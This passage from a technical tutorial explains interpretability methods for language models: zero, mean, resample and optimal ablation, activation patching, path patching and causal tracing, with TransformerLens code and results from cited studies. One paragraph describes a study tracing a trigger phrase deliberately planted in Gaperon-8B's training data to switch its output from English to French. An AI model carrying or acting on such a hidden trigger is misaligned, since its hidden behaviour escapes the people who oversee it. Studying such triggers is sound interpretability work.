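| Resample | $a(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from *D* | How does it do if the component responds to some other prompt? |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(M(x; a), M(x))$ | How well could it do with any single fixed value there? |

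The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the unedited model's. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson initialize it at the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen.

None of the four replacements depends on the current prompt. Some studies instead add random noise to the activation. Li and Janson classify this as a partial ablation because part of the original signal remains.

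### A constant part and a varying part

Any activation can be written as its mean plus whatever is left over:

$$a(x) = \bar{a} + v(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[v(x)] = 0$$

Zero ablation removes both the mean of the component's output and $v(x)$, the part that depends on the prompt. Mean ablation removes only $v(x)$. Resampling also keeps the mean, but it replaces $v(x)$ with the same part from another prompt.

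A toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose "Mary" is the correct answer to every prompt in the dataset, and the logit difference is the sum of two heads' contributions. Head P adds 2 on every prompt. Head Q adds 1 on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest. The table shows the average size of the change in the logit difference from ablating each head.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
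|---|---|---|---|
| Head P (always +2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Head Q (+1 or −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P matters twice as much as Q under zero ablation but not at all under mean ablation. Resampling Q changes the result by 0 if the random prompt has the same sign and by 2 if it doesn't, which averages to 1. The table uses the absolute value of each change because Q's positive and negative changes would otherwise cancel, giving Q a score of zero under every method.

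Both rankings are correct, but they apply to different hypotheses. Zero ablation is the right test of whether a certain head produces the model's overall preference for "Mary", and P is the head responsible. For the hypothesis that a head carries information about the prompt, only the part of its output that varies between prompts matters. P cannot be that head, because its output is the same for every prompt. Most hypotheses about circuits are of this second kind, including the one about a head that copies "Mary" to the final "to".

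For a component that affects the output only by adding to it, there is a general version. If its contribution to the logit difference has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change is

$$\text{zero: } \mu^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad\quad \text{mean: } \sigma^2 \qquad\quad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2$$

Zero and mean ablation therefore agree whenever $\mu$ is small compared with $\sigma$. Resampling gives twice the figure for mean ablation because it removes the right signal and also adds a wrong one. In a real transformer, later layers respond non-linearly to the edit, so these formulas are only a guide.

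### Which prompts to average over

Which part of an activation is constant depends on the dataset. For example, a head that copies the correct name might add 2 to the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" when "Mary" is correct, and subtract 2 when "John" is. If every reference prompt has "Mary" as its answer, the head's mean contribution is +2. Mean ablation on those prompts then changes nothing, and a researcher would conclude that the head is useless. If each name is the answer to half the prompts, the mean is 0, and ablation lowers the correct name's logit by 2 relative to the other name's on every prompt.

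The reference prompts have to vary in whatever the hypothesis is about, because the ablation doesn't remove anything they have in common, which stays in the mean. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used IOI prompts in which they had replaced the names with random distinct ones. No name occurs twice in such a prompt, so the average keeps information about the sentence template but not about who the indirect object is.

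Li and Subramani take a separate mean at each token position so that they don't mix the value at "to" with the value at a comma. If a prompt is longer than all the reference prompts, they use the mean over all positions.

### Zeroing a head in code

The `zero_head` function from the previous section set `hook_z` to zero for head 9 of layer 9 at the final "to". To see exactly what that removes, a researcher can save the attention layer's output during the edited run and subtract it from the cached original:

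```python
saved = {}

def save(x, hook):
    saved["attn_out"] = x.clone()

model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[
    ("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", zero_head),
    ("blocks.9.hook_attn_out", save),
])

removed = cache["blocks.9.hook_attn_out"] - saved["attn_out"]  # [1, 15, 768]
```

At the last position, "to", `removed` contains the 768 numbers that the head was adding to the residual stream, and it is zero everywhere else. The other 11 heads and the layer's output bias still contribute to the stream at "to", and head 9 still computes the same attention pattern. Head 9 also still adds to the stream at the 14 earlier positions, and heads in layers 10 and 11 can move that information to the last position. Setting `z[:, :, 9, :] = 0` removes the head's contribution at every position.

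The effect of `zero_head` also depends on the weight processing from the previous section, because `hook_z` includes the head's value bias $b_V$ only with raw weights. Suppose one of the head's 64 numbers is 0.8 with raw weights, and 0.5 of that is the bias. With processed weights the number is 0.3, so the same code removes 0.8 from the raw model but 0.3 from the processed one. Zero ablation on the processed model is therefore equivalent to setting the raw model's activation to $b_V$.

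Mean ablation doesn't have this problem. If the average over the reference prompts is 0.7 with raw weights, it is 0.2 with processed weights, and replacing the value with the average lowers the value by 0.1 either way. Resample and optimal ablation also avoid the problem, because a shift in the activation shifts the replacement by the same amount. Comparing zero-ablation results between two studies requires knowing whether each used raw or processed weights.

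The other replacements need a set of reference prompts, here a list of IOI sentences with the same number of tokens:

```python
name = "blocks.9.attn.hook_z"
_, ref = model.run_with_cache(reference_prompts, names_filter=name)
z_ref = ref[name][:, -1, 9, :]            # [prompts, 64]

def set_head(value):
    def fn(z, hook):
        z = z.clone()
        z[:, -1, 9, :] = value
        return z
    return fn

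i = torch.randint(len(z_ref), (1,)).item()
for value in (0.0, z_ref.mean(dim=0), z_ref[i]):
    edited = model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[(name, set_head(value))])
    print(logit_diff(edited))
```

The three printed numbers are the logit differences under zero, mean and resample ablation. A single resample result depends heavily on which prompt was drawn, so in a real experiment you would average over many random draws.

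### The case against zero, and some replies

Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Because of the value bias, two versions of GPT-2 small can give the same predictions for every text but different predictions once the same attention head's output is set to zero.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) make a stronger objection in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026). Activations are seldom zero in normal use, so zeroing one may put the model off-distribution, meaning that later layers receive input unlike any they get on ordinary text. If performance then drops, the researcher can't tell whether the model needed the component or whether the unusual input disrupted the later layers.

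In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of about five to ten heads in two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason by distillation. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing the heads they had found with trivia questions reduced the score to 0 on all four benchmarks, including a mathematics test (AMC) on which the intact model scored 66.2. Those heads may be essential to every kind of reasoning, but it seems at least as likely that zeroing them broke the model's ability to produce sensible text. Either would explain a score of 0. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the heads associated with reasoning raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 40.0 to 53.3. That is only about four more problems, so the gain may be noise.

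Mean ablation is milder, but Hanna and colleagues note that it can also go off-distribution. An average needn't resemble any of the values used to compute it. In the toy case, head Q has a mean of 0, a value it never produces.

Resampling avoids that, since every replacement is a value the component produced on some prompt, but that value may not fit the rest of the run. If a name-copying head writes "Susan" into a prompt about John and Mary, later layers receive conflicting information about who is present. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, or it can "spoof" later layers by inserting false or inconsistent information. Hanna and colleagues prefer to take the replacement from a closely matched prompt, which leaves fewer inconsistencies. The next section covers that method.

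Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's method for minimizing spoofing. Replacements that carry no information about the prompt all delete the same information, so the one that does the least damage must involve the least spoofing. Li and Janson prove that no replacement of this kind can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, $a^*$. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is the average of theirs, which can't be lower than the lowest of them.

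They then compared the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, ablating every head and MLP in turn. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. By their reasoning, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component does not come from losing information about the prompt. The mean would be the optimal constant if GPT-2 were as linear as the toy case and the loss were a squared error, so the gap between mean and optimal ablation reflects non-linearity in the later layers and in the loss.

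Optimal ablation needs a separate training run for each component, and the constant it learns may be a value that the model would never produce. Ablating hundreds of components together adds hundreds of newly trained vectors, and some of the ablated model's success may be due to that training. Optimal ablation also can't detect head P, because the best constant for P is 2. Li and Janson would count the damage from zeroing P as spoofing, but that damage would show a researcher where the model's standing preference for "Mary" comes from.

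So zero ablation has a legitimate use, and it works on any task because it requires no reference prompts. How unnatural a zero activation is also depends on the unit being ablated. In one of their checks, Li and Subramani zeroed features from sparse autoencoders. Each layer had about 16,000 features, of which roughly 100 are active on a typical token. Zero is therefore the usual value for any one of those features, so the objection that zero is unnatural mostly doesn't apply.

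### Using two replacements on the same component

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) measured how much ablation methods disagree. They split GPT-2 small into 24 parts, the attention sublayer and the MLP in each of its 12 layers. In separate edits at the final position, they replaced each part's output with zero or with its output on another prompt. They picked that prompt at random from the ten most similar to the original in logit margin and in how much each layer contributed to it. They scored each edit by the average squared change in the margin $Y$, divided by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, and subtracted the zero score from the swap score.

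In the linear case with fully random donors, the formulas above give this difference directly:

$$\frac{2\sigma^2 - (\mu^2 + \sigma^2)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\sigma^2 - \mu^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

It is positive when the component's variation is larger than its constant part and negative when it is smaller. Head P gets −2 and head Q gets +0.5. Guo and colleagues also treat any single score above 1 as a warning that the edit has gone off-distribution. Zeroing P would trigger this warning, since it gives a score of 2.

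On a factual recall task, the first MLP in GPT-2 small ranked ninth of the 24 parts by zero ablation but first by the paired method. Swapping its output did 2.31 times as much damage as zeroing it. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the unedited model's top prediction was "Yahoo". Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt about the location of the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" down to 95th place. A researcher using only zero ablation would probably have overlooked this MLP. However, part of the larger effect comes from the wrong content that the swap introduces, which is why the resample formula has a factor of 2.

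### How much the choice changes results

Zero and mean ablation give nearly the same results in several recent models. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLPs. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons. Their conclusions also held under mean ablation.

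Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found a clear exception. They tested seven models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 67 points of English grammar. For each point, they ablated the 1% of residual-stream units that responded most differently to the two kinds of sentence, then measured accuracy as how often the model still preferred the grammatical one. The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

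The paper's explanation is that mean activations are close to zero in the five models with high correlations (on the order of 0.0001 or less), while in GPT-2 XL they are often far from zero. This follows from the decomposition, since zeroing an activation and setting it to its mean are nearly the same edit when $\bar{a}$ is nearly zero. The explanation would be more convincing if the paper made clear whether each unit got its own mean or all of them shared one. A mean pooled over many units can be near zero just because positive and negative units cancel.

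Despite the high correlations, the comparison with random units also depended on the ablation method. Zero ablation of the located units lowered performance by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. With mean ablation, the figures were 7.88% and 5.82%. Ablating the located units did about the same damage with either method, but the smaller gap under mean ablation made the evidence that they were special much weaker.

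In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a three-way comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to test whether a model uses separate neurons for language and for formal, physical and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they picked the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed to matter most and replaced them while the model did a different task. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when both tasks came from the same domain.

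| Domain | Matched prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Under every method, ablating the same neurons lowered scores less on tasks in other domains, by 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the replacement values, though the effect sizes do. Values from a matched prompt with a different answer did two to eight times as much damage as the mean or zero. Han and colleagues attribute this to those values pushing the model towards a wrong answer. The difference probably also arises because the researchers chose the neurons with a method that estimates the effect of this same replacement. The most affected domain also changes, from formal reasoning under mean ablation to language under zero ablation.

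When an effect is small, whether it appears can depend on what replaces the ablated activations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits in Pythia, a family of open models, by keeping each circuit and ablating the rest of the model. The circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs they were extracted from than on other inputs. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling (p ≤ 0.028), but in none with mean ablation. With zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation. That is plausible, but in the larger models, baseline accuracy in the mean-ablation test was already close to zero, which left little to compare.

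Zero ablation can produce its oddest results in tests that ablate most of a model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that kept only heads with relevance scores near zero and zeroed the other candidate heads. The model retained 69.9% of its accuracy, yet zeroing those supposedly sufficient heads reduced its accuracy by only 5.6%. One explanation in the paper is that zeroing the other heads also removed some that had been interfering with the answer.

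The choice of ablation method seems to matter a good deal in GPT-2 small. In their IOI comparison, Li and Janson also ranked the components by the damage from replacing each activation with its value on a matched prompt with different names. The zero-ablation ranking correlated with this one at only 0.590, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation. For a hypothesis about which name a head copies, mean ablation over prompts with varied names is a sensible default, as it needs one extra cached run and no training. Zero ablation is still worth running alongside it. A head that matters under zero but not under mean ablation probably supplies something constant, as head P does, rather than information about which name to choose.

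## Activation patching: exchanging activations between two prompts

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on another prompt. Resampling picks that prompt at random, but in activation patching the researcher picks one that differs from the original only in the point under test. The replacement then changes little besides the information the hypothesis is about.

### The three runs

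The experiment uses a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs only in a detail that makes a different answer correct. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs. The first caches the activations on the clean prompt, and the second runs the corrupted prompt as a baseline. The third, the patched run, repeats the corrupted prompt while a hook replaces one activation with its cached value from the clean run. The code below uses the model and the `logit_diff` function from earlier.

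```python
clean     = "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
corrupted = "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"
```

clean_logits, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
corrupted_logits, corrupted_cache = model.run_with_cache(corrupted)

def patch(name, pos, cache):
    def fn(x, hook):
        x = x.clone()
        x[:, pos] = cache[name][:, pos]
        return x
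    return name, fn

stream = "blocks.6.hook_resid_pre"
patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted, fwd_hooks=[patch(stream, 10, clean_cache)]
)
for out in (clean_logits, corrupted_logits, patched_logits):
    print(logit_diff(out))
```

The patch copies the clean run's residual stream at the repeated name (index 10) into the corrupted run, on entry to layer 6. The clean run should give a positive logit difference and the corrupted run a negative one. The patched run's logit difference usually falls between the two. Researchers often rescale it so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

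In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list four other names for the method: interchange intervention, resample ablation, causal mediation analysis and causal tracing. They advise against "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one, and others only for a version that corrupts the prompt with random noise.

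TransformerLens has functions that repeat the patched run over many activations. One of them, `get_act_patch_attn_head_all_pos_every`, patches each head's output, query, key, value and attention pattern in turn, which takes 720 runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The function's documentation names the older `HookedTransformer` as the model class, so anyone using the new bridge should first check one of the function's results against a hand-written patch.

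### The pair of prompts defines the question

If an activation is the same in both runs, replacing it changes nothing, so patching can find only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. The two prompts above are identical through index 9, and activations do not depend on later tokens, so every activation at indices 0 to 9 is the same in both runs. Patching the residual stream at the first "Mary" (index 4) therefore has no effect at any layer, although the model could not give the right answer without that name.

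The method's main advantage over ablation is that the researcher can choose what to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from an Italian version would locate where the model represents the language of the text. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" would locate where it recalls facts about the landmark. Neither pair would reveal a component that makes the model answer with a place of some kind, since both prompts in each pair require one.

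The table adapts their list of corruptions for the indirect object task. The clean prompt has the names "John and Mary … John", and its answer is "Mary".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and whether it comes first or second |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer (it still comes second) |
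| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Both names, but not the pattern of repetition |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | The last name, and whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and whether any name occurs twice |

Suppose a head encodes only that the answer is the second of the two names, not which name it is. Patching with the first pair would reveal the head's effect, but patching with the second pair would not, because the answer comes second in both prompts and the head's output is the same. Using both pairs therefore distinguishes information about the name's position from information about its identity.

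Zhang and Nanda show how much the choice of corrupted prompt can matter. They patched every attention head in GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the repeated name by replacing it with the other name, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name, but only one of the three name movers, which copy a name to the final position. When they instead replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones, they detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. This makes sense because "Mary" does not occur anywhere in the second kind of corrupted prompt. Patching a name mover can restore the name because its output contains the copied name, while patching an S-inhibition head only changes where later heads attend.

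Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes when looking for a hypothesis, because these narrow down what each component tracks. They recommend confirming a circuit with prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle.

The two runs can also use the same prompt in different models. *Weight Patching* (2026) copies activations from a specialised model into a base model to trace how the two differ.

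### Denoising and noising

The patched run above copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising is the reverse:

```python
noised_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    clean, fwd_hooks=[patch(stream, 10, corrupted_cache)]
)
```

Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests measure different things, using a small circuit in which a component C reads from components A and B, and only C affects the output. In the table, 1 stands for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one.

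| Run | A | B | C if it needs both (AND) | C if it needs either (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, no patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the AND gate, denoising A or B alone does nothing, but noising either one breaks the behaviour. With the OR gate, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising one alone does nothing. Denoising or noising C has an effect with both gates.

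This is because denoising A and noising B both leave A clean and B corrupted. If the output is then 1, denoising A has restored the behaviour and noising B has failed to break it. If the output is 0, denoising A has failed to restore the behaviour and noising B has broken it. So for any gate with these two inputs, denoising A works exactly when noising B does not.

The same equivalence holds exactly for the residual stream at a single layer, because later layers depend only on that stream. For the two prompts above, denoising index 10 on entry to layer 6 must give the same logits as noising indices 11 to 14 there, since the earlier positions are identical in both runs. Comparing the two sets of logits is also a good test of the patching code.

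A denoising patch that does nothing is therefore weak evidence against a component. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The AND gate is a counterexample, because patching A alone leaves the output unchanged even though A carries half of what C needs. In a transformer, an AND gate can arise when a later component needs information from two sources, and an OR gate can arise when one head can substitute for another, as backup heads do.

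Patching in both directions helps to tell these cases apart. A component that has an effect only under noising probably needs another component to produce the behaviour, and one that has an effect only under denoising probably has a substitute. But a component can matter even if patching it has no effect in either direction. Suppose the behaviour needs either A and B together or a third component D alone. Denoising A doesn't restore the behaviour because B is still corrupted, and noising A doesn't break it because D is still clean.

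### Why denoising finds a cross-section

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion, so noising identifies the whole circuit. Denoising them one at a time identifies only the neuron.

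The neuron's clean activation comes from a run in which the head and both embeddings also had their clean values. Copying it into the corrupted run carries over the result of all the earlier steps, so none of them need patching. A successful denoising patch shows that the information passes through the patched activation, but not how it got there or which later components use it.

A set of activations that restores the behaviour when denoised is a cross-section of the circuit, because it includes at least one activation from every route the behaviour depends on. Suppose a behaviour needs two separate chains of three components each. Denoising the middle component of both chains restores the behaviour, although this patches only two of the six components. Denoising the first or last component of both chains works equally well, so the middle components are not special.

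Some patches restore the clean answer in any model, so they reveal nothing about the mechanism. For the John and Mary prompts, patching index 10 before layer 0 always restores it completely because the inputs differ only there. Patching index 14 after layer 11 does too, because the model computes its prediction from that activation. The informative results come from patches between these two points. *Weight Patching* makes a related distinction between locating where information takes effect during a run, which activation patching does, and finding which weights produce it, which requires changing the weights.

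### From coarse to fine

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller parts, partly because the residual stream takes fewer runs. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, there are 180 places to patch the residual stream (the input to each layer at each position), 360 to patch the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs, and 2,160 to patch individual heads. There are also 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the earlier head in each pair can influence the later head's query, key or value. With the prompts above, a researcher can skip the first ten positions.

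Starting with small parts can also miss an effect. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers had planted a trigger in its training data, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. For the corrupted run, the researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise. They scored each patch by how much of the model's preference for French words it restored.

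They first patched the residual stream at the last position. Recovery was low in the earliest layers and rose steeply between layers 3 and 7. Restoring the stream at all nine trigger positions recovered about 100% from layer 0 onwards. The information was therefore present from the start and moved into the last position between layers 3 and 7.

Next they patched layer outputs. Patching the final layer's MLP recovered 62% of the effect, and patching layer 17, the attention layer with the largest effect, recovered 22%. Most MLPs in between had negative scores, from −5% to −20%. The researchers attribute these to a mismatch between the clean output and the corrupted activations around it, rather than to those MLPs suppressing French.

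Finally, they patched the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. No head recovered more than about 3%, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25%. A researcher who began by patching individual heads might have concluded that attention in these layers did very little.

Researchers can also patch groups of positions together. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches the question tokens in Gemma-4-E4B-it, the "filler" tokens in the response (line breaks and indentation), and both groups at once. Comparing the results can show whether one group substitutes for the other, as in an OR gate.

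### Path patching

An ordinary patch on a head affects every later component that reads from it. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from the head. To noise the path from head A to a later head B:

1. Run both prompts and cache their activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A's output set to its corrupted value. Freeze every other component between A and B at its clean value, and record the input that B receives.
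3. Run the clean prompt once more without freezing anything. Replace B's input with the recorded one and let all later components respond as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the unedited clean run.

The freezing in step 2 keeps the other terms in the residual stream constant. If $x_B$ is the stream that B reads and $a_A$ is A's output, the recorded input at each position is

$$\tilde{x}_B = x_B^{\text{clean}} - a_A^{\text{clean}} + a_A^{\text{corrupted}}.$$

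The researcher can also replace only B's query, key or value in step 3. Replacing the query shows whether A affects where B attends, while replacing the value shows whether A supplies information that B copies.

If the receiver is the final logits, step 2 already gives the answer. The code below compares the total effect of noising head 9 of layer 9 at the final "to" with its direct effect on the logits.

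```python
def patch_head(layer, head, cache):
    name = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z"
    def fn(z, hook):
        z = z.clone()
        z[:, -1, head] = cache[name][:, -1, head]
        return z
    return name, fn

def freeze(name):
    return name, lambda x, hook: clean_cache[name].clone()

later = ["blocks.9.hook_mlp_out"]
for l in (10, 11):
    later += [f"blocks.{l}.hook_attn_out", f"blocks.{l}.hook_mlp_out"]

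edit = patch_head(9, 9, corrupted_cache)
total = model.run_with_hooks(clean, fwd_hooks=[edit])
direct = model.run_with_hooks(clean, fwd_hooks=[edit] + [freeze(n) for n in later])
print(logit_diff(clean_logits), logit_diff(total), logit_diff(direct))
```

The five frozen tensors cover every later head and MLP, so only the final normalisation still responds to the edit. If `total` and `direct` give different logit differences, later components are adding to the head's effect or cancelling part of it.

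Path patching can distinguish what Heimersheim and Nanda call mediation and amplification. Suppose noising head A lowers the logit difference by 2. A may act only through a later head B (mediation), or A may contribute 1 directly while B reads A's output and adds another 1 (amplification). Noising only the direct path from A to the logits would lower the logit difference by 0 under mediation and by 1 under amplification. Patching B on its own would also provide a clue, since its effect would be 2 under mediation and 1 under amplification. However, a result of 1 would not show whether the rest of A's effect goes directly to the logits or through a third component.

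The difference between a cross-section and the full circuit applies to paths too. In the Nobel example, denoising the path from "Nobel" to the head together with the path from "Peace" to the neuron restores the answer. When noising everything outside the circuit, a researcher has to leave three paths clean, because the answer also depends on the path from the head to the neuron.

Whether a path counts as direct depends on which components the researcher freezes. Some versions of the method freeze only the attention heads and recompute the MLPs' outputs, so a "direct" path may run through several MLPs. The run in step 2 also mixes clean and corrupted activations in a way that no single prompt would produce, which can put the model off-distribution.

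### Origins in causal mediation analysis

The idea of swapping an internal value comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. In Pearl's example, a drug affects a disease directly, but it also causes headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a neuron or an attention head as the mediator, the intermediate step that aspirin is in Pearl's example.

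They studied gender bias in GPT-2 with prompts such as "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. Write $y(p, z_q)$ for this ratio on prompt $p$ when component $z$ has its activation from prompt $q$, with $n$ for the nurse prompt and $m$ for the man prompt. They defined three effects, each of which they divided by $y(n, z_n)$:

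$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= y(m, z_m) - y(n, z_n)\\
\text{direct} &= y(m, z_n) - y(n, z_n)\\
\text{indirect} &= y(n, z_m) - y(n, z_n)
\end{aligned}$$

Patching a component's activation from the man prompt into the nurse prompt measures its indirect effect. The direct effect here includes every route that bypasses the component, even those through other heads, so it is broader than the direct effect in path patching.

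Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives $y(m, z_m) - y(m, z_n)$, which is the effect of patching in the opposite direction. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which means the two patching directions gave similar results on their task. The two directions give different results for the AND and OR gates.

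They also patched attention patterns in GPT-2 small on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. Patching ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144. The other 134 may still have contributed, because many heads reduced the effect and partly cancelled the contributions of others.

### Causal tracing of factual recall

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the three runs to investigate where a model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, should predict "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they kept the prompt but added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. They then restored clean activations one location at a time.

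Across 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, the noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, raised this probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in late layers also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

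Restoring the output of one MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so ten adjacent layers were restored at a time. At the last subject token, the best window of MLPs added 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

They also ran an early form of path patching, in which they restored the clean residual stream at a subject token but froze the MLPs there at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, but restoring it in higher layers still did. Freezing attention instead did not produce this change. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact at the last subject token and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. These results may not show where to edit a fact.

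The pattern was similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), but it is an average, and some facts don't follow it. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, for example, the important token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the experiment, extended it to grammatical agreement, and found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had thought.

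### Noise or token replacement

Adding noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt, and it works for subjects with no counterpart of the same length. But noisy embeddings are unlike anything the model was trained on. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping the key tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum".

In one experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, researchers patched MLP outputs at the last subject token, using 145 pairs of prompts. The patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompts with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they replaced tokens instead. Across window sizes (the number of adjacent layers patched together), the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

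Their evidence about the cause comes from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the name movers give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the repeated name leaves this mechanism intact, and the heads attend to the other name. Adding noise instead splits their attention, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after a swap, where 1 is full recovery, but only 0.49 after noise. The noise seems to have damaged the name movers in a way that restoring the S-inhibition heads could not repair.

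Noise also made a head in layer 0 look harmful, although other evidence suggests that this head helps the model detect the repeated name. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a date range with a later year, noise and replacement identified mostly different heads. Earlier work with more elaborate methods had also found four of the five heads that replacement detected.

Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and don't claim that the results from noise are illusory. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. Part of the gap on factual recall may also arise simply because replacing one landmark with another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, while noise may remove it. The noise experiment would then test a broader question. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable prompt exists.

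The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than the noise Meng and colleagues used.

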